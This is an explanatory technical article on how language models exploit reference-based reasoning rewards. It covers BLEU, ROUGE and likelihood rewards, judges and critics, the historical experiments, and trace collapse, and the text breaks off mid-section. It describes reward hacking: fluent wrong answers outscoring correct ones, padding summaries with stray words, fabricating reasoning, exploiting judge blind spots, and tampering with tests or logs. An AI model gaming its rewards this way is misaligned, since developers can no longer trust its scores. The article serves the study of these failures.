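# How language models exploit reasoning rewards built from expert answers and demonstrations

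## What are reference-based rewards, and what counts as exploiting one?

A reference-based reward is a score given to a language model's output by comparing it with an answer that an expert or a stronger model has already written. Developers use these rewards to train models to reason through tasks where no program can check the answer, such as legal questions, diagnoses, essays and long proofs. The comparison is an imperfect measure of quality, so training can raise the score without improving the answers, or even while making them worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploiting the reward.

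### Training by reinforcement

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over responses to a prompt, known in reinforcement learning as the policy. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the training of such models to three ideas: generating several attempts, evaluating them with an external signal, and raising the probability of the ones that succeeded.

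The last step has a compact formula. Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace, $a$ for the answer and $\pi$ for the policy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the direction of each update as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}\;\nabla \log \pi(z, a \mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ is this response's reward minus some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so if a response that scored well contains a sound deduction, a stock phrase and a lucky guess, all three become more likely.

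Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the dominant algorithm in this line of work, samples a group of responses to each prompt from the policy and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The usual version also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the initial model.

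Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can make a tiny difference in reward count as much as a large one. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages. So a scorer's slight, irrelevant preference for one phrase can push the policy as hard as correctly separating a right answer from wrong ones, provided nothing else in the group separates the responses. If all four rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the normalized rewards to zero. Some variants subtract the mean without dividing by the spread, which leaves small differences small.

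### Where no program can check

When a program does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program extracts the final answer to a maths problem and compares it with the known answer, or runs generated code against tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, is the standard example of how well this can work.

Most questions that people care about do not come with such a program. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer, and they concede that the boundary is often blurry. Their main example is the long mathematical proof, where the whole text is the answer and an expert has to read it. (A proof checker such as Lean can settle a proof that someone has put into its formal language. Ordinary mathematical prose is not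 in that language.)

Answers are also hard to check in law and medicine, where a correct answer is often a phrase or a paragraph. Su and colleagues worked with 638,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects, with basic medicine and law among the most frequent. They found that rules could verify the answers to only 45.4% of multi-subject questions, against 60.3% for mathematics. Mathematics benchmarks can understate the difficulty. Reference answers in GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, are one word long, while those in the school questions that Su and colleagues collected average between 34 and 54 words. Medical researchers have partly worked around the problem by training on closed-ended questions, which a program can mark, and using a language model to judge the rest, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language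 Models* (2026).

Writing is harder still because good answers vary so much. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reply to a harmful request. A good reply explains the risk, refuses, cites the relevant rule and offers a safer alternative, and no single part of it could serve as the answer for a program to match.

These fields do have plenty of expert answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point to highly upvoted posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The obvious way to use them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the expert's text directly. Cai and colleagues see two problems with it. SFT does not seem to produce the reasoning behaviour that large-scale reinforcement learning produces. It also trains the model to continue text from the dataset,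 whereas in use the model has to continue its own. Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the policy learns from text it generated itself, but it needs a way to score that text against the expert's answer.

### Four ways to measure against a reference

The simplest measure is an overlap reward, which is higher when the model's answer shares more words or phrases with the reference, or has a more similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). One version uses BLEU, a machine translation score based on the word sequences two texts share. Jiang and colleagues consider BLEU too noisy and reward keywords instead. A language model picks out key points from the reference and a few keywords for each point, and the keywords together make up about 15% of the text. The content reward is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same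 order in the reference and the model's answer, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer keyword list.

A likelihood reward does without any comparison of two texts. *GeneralThinker* (2026) describes the procedure plainly: take the policy's response, keep the reasoning, delete the final answer, put the reference answer in its place, and feed the result back into the policy. The reward is the log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer $a^*$ at that point, summed over its tokens:

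$$r = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_t \log \pi(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$$

Likelihood-based rewards score a reasoning trace by how probable it makes the reference answer, since a useful trace should make the right answer easier to predict. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the formula contains the trace and the reference but not the policy's own answer, so training need not sample an answer. Variants use the plain probability or an average over tokens.

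A judge is a separate language model that reads the response beside the reference and returns a grade. Su and colleagues' judge reads the question, the reference and only the last step of the solution, and is told to answer NO when that step is unclear or incomplete. The reward is either the verdict or a softer score based on the judge's probability for it. Rubrics also belong to this family. They are checklists that a strong model can draft from the reference answer and a judge then applies.

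Finally, the reward can come from a learned critic that trains alongside the policy. In Cai and colleagues' method, the critic receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and must identify the expert's answer or declare a tie. The critic earns reward when it is right, and the policy earns reward when the critic is wrong. Both can earn some reward for a tie.

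| Family | What the reward measures | What goes into the score | What stays out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Words, phrases or embedding direction in common with the reference | The policy's text and the reference | Whether the statement is true; good answers in other words |
| Likelihood | The probability of the reference after the policy's own trace | Question, trace, reference | The answer the policy would have given; other valid answers |
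| Judge with reference | A language model's grade | Question, reference, and the policy's answer or just its last line | The trace, if the judge reads only the answer; merits the reference does not mention |
| Learned critic | The critic's failure to tell policy from expert | Question and both answers | The trace; any standard of truth apart from the expert's answer |

### One question, four scores

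A medical question asks what happens to the effect of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, when a patient taking it starts eating much more spinach. The expert's reference answer is "The anticoagulant effect of warfarin decreases, because spinach is rich in vitamin K." One policy response, the plain one, is correct and ends with "Blood clots more readily, since the greens undo part of what the pills do." Another, the polished one, is dangerously wrong and ends with "The anticoagulant effect of warfarin increases, because spinach is rich in vitamin K."

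Rewards based on word overlap can score a wrong answer above a right one. Su and colleagues tried Jaccard similarity as a reward, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The polished, wrong answer scores 12/14, or 0.86. The plain, right one shares only "the" and "of" with the reference and scores 2/24, or 0.08. Keyword matching has the same problem. If the keywords are "warfarin", "decreases" and "vitamin K", the wrong answer scores two thirds and the right one scores zero.

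The likelihood reward depends on the reasoning trace, not the final response. Suppose the plain response came after sound reasoning in everyday words, and the policy then gives each word of the reference a probability of 0.3, except "decreases", which gets 0.9. Suppose the polished response came after a trace full of the expert's vocabulary that reasoned the wrong way, and every word then gets 0.8 except "decreases", which gets 0.1. With these invented figures, the log probabilities sum to about −14.6 for the sound trace and −5.0 for the unsound one, so the unsound trace gets the higher reward. It would still do so if its probability for "decreases" were one in a thousand, because the word that states the medical effect is only one of thirteen in the reference. If the reference had been the single word "decreases", the sound trace would have scored much higher, which is a reason to expect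 likelihood rewards to behave better with short references than with long ones.

The judge has the best chance of grading both answers correctly, because a competent reader recognizes the paraphrase and notices "increases". But a strict judge may reject the plain answer because it never mentions the drug's effect, and a careless one may accept the polished answer because nearly everything in it matches the reference.

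The critic will probably spot the plain answer, since no expert in the dataset writes like that, and the policy will get no reward for it. The polished answer is much harder to classify. To catch it, the critic has to know or work out the direction of vitamin K's effect. Cai and colleagues let their critic reason before it decides, but a critic trained only on the labels "expert" and "policy" may never need to work this out. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on these labels teaches a critic to separate styles instead of good reasoning from bad.

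### When a high score becomes an exploit

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), separates the true objective $r^*$, which is what the developers actually want, from the proxy reward $\tilde{r}$, which is what training optimizes. It calls the difference $r^* - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap. One wrong answer with a high score is a scoring error, whereas reward hacking occurs when optimization systematically shifts probability towards outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true objective. The survey connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

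A slightly wider definition suits reference-based rewards. An exploit is any behaviour that raises the training reward without raising the quality the reward is meant to measure, whether quality falls or stays the same. For example, a policy exploits the reward if it scores higher by reciting the expert's vocabulary but is right exactly as often as before.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives a more precise test for single responses. A response is a hack if its proxy reward is above one threshold and its gold reward, a trustworthy score that training never uses, is below another. By this test, the polished warfarin answer is a hack under an overlap reward. The policy is exploiting the reward only if training also makes such answers more common.

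There is also a theoretical reason to expect reward hacking. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or one of the two is constant. The proof shows that such hacking policies exist, but whether training will find them, and how soon, is a question for experiment.

Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what they act on. At the feature level, a policy inflates surface traits such as length or formatting. At the representation level, it gets a good score without doing the real work, for instance by fabricating its reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits blind spots in the judge or reward model. At the environment level, it rewrites tests or tampers with logs, which matters less here because a reference-based scorer usually just reads text.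 They say RLVR can also be exploited, since a checker that looks only at the final answer will accept a lucky guess.

Drift, a gradual change in length or format that the reward favours but the task does not require, can look like an exploit. Longer answers may also be better answers, so drift counts as an exploit only if it earns reward without improving quality.

Plain training failure is different because the reward does not rise. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain how this happens when the reward is the raw probability of a long reference. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Every response then gets a reward near zero, and the policy learns nothing.

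An honest mistake is a wrong answer that the reward did not encourage, so the policy would have given it about as often before training as after. The distinction does not depend on intent, since an exploit needs only an update rule that keeps reinforcing whatever scored well.

All of these distinctions depend on knowing the true quality, and that knowledge is missing in law, medicine and writing. Experimenters therefore often use a task with a gold-standard verifier, a checker whose verdict they can take as the truth. They train with a reference-based reward and use the verifier only to measure the result. Cai and colleagues do this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining four integers to make 24, whose solutions are quick to check. Their poetry task has no such checker, so they had GPT-5 grade the poems, which makes their measure of success another proxy.

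## What happens when a model is rewarded for matching the expert's wording?

Overlap rewards came from machine translation and summarization, where researchers had long used overlap scores to grade systems. Around 2015, they began training neural text generators directly on these scores. Several of these teams also asked people to read the results, so the early studies show fairly well when a rising score meant better text and when it did not.

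### How the scores count a match

BLEU measures how much of the response also appears in the reference. For phrases of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share $p_n$ of the response's $n$-word phrases that the reference contains. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right),\qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

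The weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each, $c$ is the length of the response, and $r$ is the length of the reference. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a model could score well by writing only three words that are likely to match the reference.

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries that puts more emphasis on how much of the reference the response covers. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word phrases that appear in the response. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the LCS length divided by the response length $c$, and recall is the LCS length divided by the reference length $r$. Their harmonic mean, F1, simplifies to $2\cdot\text{LCS}/(c+r)$.

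Suppose the reference is "the contract is not enforceable". The answer "the contract is enforceable" is wrong, but all four of its words appear in the reference in the same order, so its precision is 4/4, its recall is 4/5, and its F1 is 0.89. The answer "No court would uphold this agreement" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

BLEU penalizes the wrong answer a little more, because dropping "not" breaks up the longer phrases. The plain formula gives zero to any response without a matching four-word phrase, so trainers smooth it. One common rule adds one to the matches and to the total at each phrase length. With this rule, the wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.55 against 0.19 for the right one, whose score comes entirely from the smoothing.

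Embedding similarity is meant to give credit to paraphrases. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. BERTScore instead pairs each word in one text with its nearest match in the other. The sentence about the court would now earn some credit. The missing "not" remains a problem because two sentences that differ by only one word usually have similar vectors.

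### Translation and summaries, 2015 to 2020

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues trained the standard text generators of the time on the metrics researchers used to test them. Like Cai and colleagues a decade later, they objected that next-word training never shows the model its own words. They also objected that the training loss was different from the score researchers reported.

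Their method, MIXER, starts from a model already trained to predict the next word. It applies reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence, then gradually extends it back to the beginning. Reinforcement learning from a randomly initialized model never converged, because random draws from a vocabulary of about ten thousand words almost never earn a reward.

MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.0 to 16.2 on news headlines, and BLEU from 17.7 to 20.7 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on image captions. Nobody rated the outputs, but the headline models were also scored on the metric they weren't trained on. The model trained on ROUGE-2 scored only 5.80 on BLEU, against 8.16 for the model trained without reinforcement learning. So part of what it learned was specific to ROUGE-2 and lowered its BLEU score. The model trained on BLEU still improved on ROUGE-2,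 to 15.1.

Google tried a similar method on a much stronger system and had human raters evaluate it. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes training the system on 36 million English–French sentence pairs with the ordinary loss, then fine-tuning it on a reward called GLEU. GLEU counts matching phrases of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. The wrong contract answer gets 0.5. During fine-tuning, Google kept the ordinary loss, with a small weight, for stability.

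Reward training raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. On a scale from 0 to 6, raters gave the translations 4.46 before the training and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations. The team offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences were too few, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU was a poor measure of quality. These doubts led the team to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data. In English–German translation, a single model gained about 0.4 BLEU points on the development data, but the gain disappeared on the test set.

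In summarization, the reward damaged the quality of the summaries. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, first by next-word prediction and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. One version used the reward alone, and another combined it with the next-word loss, which in effect acts as a language model and was meant to keep the text readable. For 100 articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

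| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-L was by far the least readable. Its summary of one motor-racing report began sensibly but ended in fragments: "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, which counts single-word matches, while the other two versions' more readable summaries scored 41.6 and 44.

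A model can raise its expected F1 by adding stray words, even when each one is unlikely to match. Let $M$ be the number of matched words and $T$ the combined length of the two texts, so that F1 is $2M/T$. If the model adds a word that has probability $q$ of extending the match, the expected score becomes $2(M+q)/(T+1)$. This is an improvement whenever $q > M/T$, or half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.39, any word with a better than one-in-five chance of matching is worth adding, and in a news summary, "in" or "and" may well have that chance. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward, producing summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

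Mixing in the next-word loss fixed the summaries' readability but did not make them accurate. For the same racing report, in which the driver Jenson Button fails to start the Bahrain race, the mixed model wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". ROUGE also matched the raters' judgments only weakly. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reused these ratings and found that metrics based on question answering tracked both readability and relevance better than ROUGE did.

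In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward had caused the gains at all. They fine-tuned a German–English translation model with a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose almost as much, to 30.72.

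Their explanation is that an always-positive reward raises the probability of whatever the model samples, and a trained model mostly samples words it already favours. This makes the model's probability distribution more peaked. Its average entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and more peaked models tend to score better on BLEU.

Simulations gave similar results. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the right token became the model's top choice within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. In the real translation model, when the top choice was wrong, the right token was in fourth place or lower about half the time. Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the initial model was already nearly right.

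An overlap score can reward habits of phrasing that are peculiar to the reference and that readers do not value. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives evidence of this from an experiment without reinforcement learning. Researchers chose between design options for an English–German system by their BLEU scores, once with ordinary references and once with references that people had paraphrased. The system tuned on the paraphrases scored 5.2 BLEU points lower, but human raters gave it 4.72 against 4.27 for the other system.

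### BLEU as a reward for chat models

By 2025 language models were far better, and Chang and colleagues tried BLEU again, this time with GRPO. They first checked whether BLEU gives the higher score to the answer people prefer, using 889 prompts from a public chatbot arena where users had chosen between two answers. With five references written by strong models, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

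A single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement, but one from a tiny model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different.

Chang and colleagues then trained three base models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, picked because the models' first attempts had the lowest BLEU scores. They included the control that Choshen's result calls for. A constant reward teaches nothing under GRPO, so they used random rewards instead. The figures are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, with a language model as the grader. (The Llama model had some supervised training before the experiment began.)

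| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Random rewards did not reproduce the gain, so it depended on the BLEU signal. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references, with the same number of update steps, matched the BLEU reward on two of the models and clearly beat it on the smallest (last row). Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, the results are compatible with the BLEU reward being an indirect way of imitating the references.

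The researchers looked for exploitation and found little. Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, counting ties. An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained 7B model above both comparison models on two of three question sets, and about level with the reward-model version on the third.

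The BLEU-trained 7B model began 27% of its responses with "Certainly!", and the 3B model began 52% that way. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had. Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so BLEU hardly rewarded it, and the habit is not an exploit as defined here.

Smaller runs on 1,000 prompts show that the gain came from hard prompts. On the hardest prompts, the 7B model reached an average of 45.3. On easy prompts, where its first attempts already resembled the references, it ended at 33.4, slightly below where it had started. A likely reason is that the untrained model often failed to answer at all. Asked for headlines about bio-energy, it produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. BLEU easily separates output like that from an answer. Once every sample is a reasonable answer, the remaining differences in BLEU come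 largely from wording, and GRPO's normalization gives even small differences as much weight as large ones.

The results also depended on the references. When these came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers tended to be several times longer than ordinary chatbot answers, the average was 34.6, almost no gain. Using BERTScore as the reward, with five references, worked about as well as using BLEU.

When Chang and colleagues made the model write a reasoning trace before its answer, and computed BLEU on the answer alone, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. They relate this drop to earlier findings that step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics and symbolic tasks but does little for other tasks or even hurts performance.

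### Matching the expert one step at a time

In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues at Google and UCLA (2025) split the expert's solution into steps and compare the model's work with one step at a time, rather than with the whole solution. The model sees the problem and the expert's first few steps, writes a private monologue, and then writes the next step. The reward depends only on how well that step matches the expert's, not on the monologue.

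The reward is $2M/T$, where $M$ counts the matched elements and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. It has the same form as ROUGE-L's F1, although the matching looks for unbroken blocks first. If elements are matched word by word, the wrong contract answer would again get 0.89. A step in the wrong format gets −1.

One experiment used an overlap reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then tested the model on competition problems whose answers a program can check. The experiment is more informative than most because this test measures whether training on an overlap reward leads to correct answers.

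| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| RLVR (final answer only) | 24.5 |
| Overlap with the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Overlap step by step | 27.6 |
| Overlap step by step, then RLVR | 28.3 |

Rewarding overlap with the expert's wording did not hurt accuracy in either form, and the stepwise form improved it. But the gains were modest and the tests were small. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the stepwise model scored 16.7% and the original model scored 13.3%, a difference of one problem.

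A filter that Deng and colleagues use in training supports the worry about normalization. It discards any prompt whose sampled responses all get nearly the same reward. Without it, average accuracy was 24.7%, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. They attribute this to such prompts carrying too weak a signal to learn from. The prompts could also do harm, because GRPO would magnify trivial differences in wording.

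The method did better on software repair, where each step is a command for the computer to run. After training on 5,000 expert sessions, the model fixed 14.8% of real programming issues when told which files to edit. The same starting model fixed 8.4% after SFT and 5.8% with no further training. One would expect rewarding overlap to work well here, because there are far fewer ways to write the command that opens a particular file than to explain a contract ruling.

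*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended clinical questions that compares medical concepts instead of words. It uses the UMLS, a standard medical vocabulary that files different names for the same thing under one identifier, so a synonym for "ceftriaxone" (an antibiotic) still counts as a match. The full reward adds a grade from a judge and a penalty for padding and repetition, the sort of behaviour that ROUGE had encouraged in summaries. Training finished on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters but collapsed in every configuration on a 7B model, which the paper connects with the KL penalty in the loss. Concept matching also gives credit to a response that mentions ceftriaxone only to rule it out, so the judge has to catch such cases.

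*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) applies embedding similarity to the reasoning trace for questions about medical images. An encoder turns each reasoning step into a vector, and the reward compares the model's sequence of steps with the expert's using dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that move at different speeds. Separate rewards check the format and whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. The exact-match reward limits what a policy can gain from sounding like an expert while getting the answer wrong, but a policy that already answers correctly can still increase its reward by making its steps resemble the expert's, whether or not they lead to the answer.

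### Does a strong initial model make a crude metric safe?

Chang and colleagues credit better base models, better references and better algorithms for BLEU's success where earlier attempts failed. Better base models plausibly help because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy samples. The 2017 summarizer evidently produced stray fragments often enough for ROUGE-L to reward them, whereas a modern model rarely ends an answer with "In. And.", so training has little to amplify.

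The older experiments make this less reassuring, because they also started from decent models. The summarizer had a readability score of 6.76 before the ROUGE reward took it down to 4.18. The next-word loss protected the other version by pulling it towards ordinary prose. Google's translator began within half a point of human translators. The BLEU reward did not harm it, but its readers gained nothing from the higher BLEU score.

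A model's strength also affects which exploits it is likely to find. A strong model seldom writes incoherent text. Its mistakes tend to be fluent sentences with one wrong word, and overlap rewards score these higher than correct paraphrases, as the contract example showed. If a policy produces both kinds of answer, the reward favours the wrong one, however good the policy was initially.

Overlap rewards have helped most where the samples differed greatly, as with base models that did not yet follow instructions, or where correct output has few wordings, as with shell commands. They were exploited or did not help when the model already wrote acceptable text and the reward scored whole passages of prose. This is consistent with the finding that BLEU training on easy prompts gained nothing. It is in some tension with Choshen and colleagues' advice that reinforcement learning works when the model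 is nearly right, but their claim is about how fast the right word can rise in the model's rankings, not whether better answers receive higher rewards.

The evidence from 2025 also comes from fairly limited tests. The main BLEU runs made a single pass over 5,000 prompts, or 1,250 updates, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Longer training might lead to exploits that don't appear in short runs.

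The mathematics experiment ran longer, for up to 30 passes, and rewarding overlap with the whole solution still left accuracy slightly higher than before. This is the best evidence that a competent model can be trained with an overlap reward without losing correctness. But for each method, Deng and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on 60 held-out problems, so the reported result would not show a later fall in accuracy. A developer can choose the stopping point this way only if some answers can be checked.

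## Why does reasoning shrink when the reward is the likelihood of the expert's answer?

Rewarding a reasoning trace for making the expert's answer more probable often encourages useful reasoning when the answer is short. When the answer is long, the trace can shrink during training until only a few tokens remain, which is called trace collapse. The policy then ends up roughly where supervised fine-tuning would have taken it.

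### From token probabilities to a reward

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ of the reference, after the question, its own trace and the reference's earlier tokens. With $T$ tokens in the reference, the log-probability reward and its two common variants are

$$r_{\log}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,\qquad r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad r_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

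*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole reference, the product of its token probabilities, as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, this probability is how often the policy would answer correctly from a given trace. The reward therefore equals the RLVR reward with exact matching on average, without the randomness of sampling a single answer. With VeriFree, a 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 33.3% to 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The same model reached 47.0% when a separate language model checked its answers.

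However, a single unlikely token can greatly change a product of probabilities. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times larger, although one synonym could explain the change, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Longer references are more likely to contain an unlikely token, and Yu and colleagues note that VeriFree's training data leaves out references longer than seven tokens. RLPR uses the average instead, subtracts the score the policy gets without reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1.

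Tang and colleagues start from the fact that a policy can reach the same answer through many traces. Their method, JEPO, samples $n$ traces and scores them as a group:

$$r_{\text{group}}=\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a^*\mid x,z_i)\right)$$

A trace's advantage is this value minus the same value computed without that trace. Suppose a group has two traces, and the reference answer has probability 0.5 after one and 0.005 after the other. JEPO gives the good trace an advantage of about 3.9 and the bad one about −0.7. Comparing the two traces by plain log-probability gives 4.6 and −4.6. JEPO penalizes the bad trace less because one good trace in the group is enough to make the answer likely.

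Conditional expectation reward (CER) scores the policy's own answer as well as its trace (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*). The score is the average probability of the reference answer over the traces that could have led to the policy's answer, so when the reference was 14, an answer of 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing.

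### Why the update has two parts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the policy. Here the policy being trained also computes the reward, so each update changes the scorer as well. Write $R(z)$ for the reward of a trace. The average reward is

$$J=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,R(z)$$

Both factors depend on the policy's parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J=\sum_z\left[R(z)\,\nabla\pi(z\mid x)+\pi(z\mid x)\,\nabla R(z)\right]$$

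Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, this is an average over sampled traces. For the log-probability reward it becomes

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\right]$$

The left part reinforces traces that score well, usually after subtracting a baseline from the score. The right part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the expert's answer, with the trace placed between the question and the answer. If the trace is empty, the left part has nothing to reinforce and the update is plain SFT.

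The other rewards have the same two parts but weight the supervised one differently.

| Reward | Weight on the supervised part |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1 for every token of the reference, whatever the trace |
| Probability (VeriFree) | The probability of the whole reference, close to zero for long answers |
| Average token probability | $p_t/T$ for token $t$ |
| Group estimate (JEPO) | 1 for the group, divided among the traces in proportion to how probable each makes the reference |

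Zhou and colleagues object to the supervised part's fixed weight of 1. In their example, a trace ends "resulting in a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. The supervised part still pushes the policy to write 6 after that trace, which teaches it that the answer need not follow from the reasoning. VeriFree gives such a trace little weight because 6 is improbable after it.

RLPR, as Yu and colleagues describe it, has no supervised term. It treats the reward as a fixed number and reinforces the whole sampled response, including the policy's own answer. Later teams that tested "average token probability" generally kept the supervised term, so their experiments don't exactly replicate RLPR.

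### Two small models on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of these rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on four datasets. MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000, have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof, which pairs theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca, which pairs general instructions with responses, have mostly long answers and about 50,000 training examples each.

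For each question, the policy wrote a group of traces of up to 1,024 tokens each, and the advantage of a trace was its reward minus the mean reward of the other traces in its group. Groups had 32 traces on the short-answer data and four on the long-answer data. The SFT baseline learned to answer without a trace.

These results are for Llama on MATH. Accuracy is measured on answers generated by always taking the model's most probable next token. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

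| Training | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 67.3 | 327 |
| Exact-match checker | 42.7 | 13.9 | 321 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 2.2 | 299 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 7.1 | 314 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 3.0 | 320 |
| SFT, no trace | 14.4 | 2.6 | 5 |

All the likelihood rewards did about as well as the checker, although their ranking changes when the model samples its answers at random. Under the log-probability reward, the trace became shorter early in training and then recovered. On the Qwen model, it grew from 222 tokens at the start of training to 381 at the end. The trace did not shorten in this way under the plain probability reward or the checker. The log-probability reward also reached a lower perplexity than SFT (2.2 against 2.6), which is good evidence that the traces helped predict the answers.

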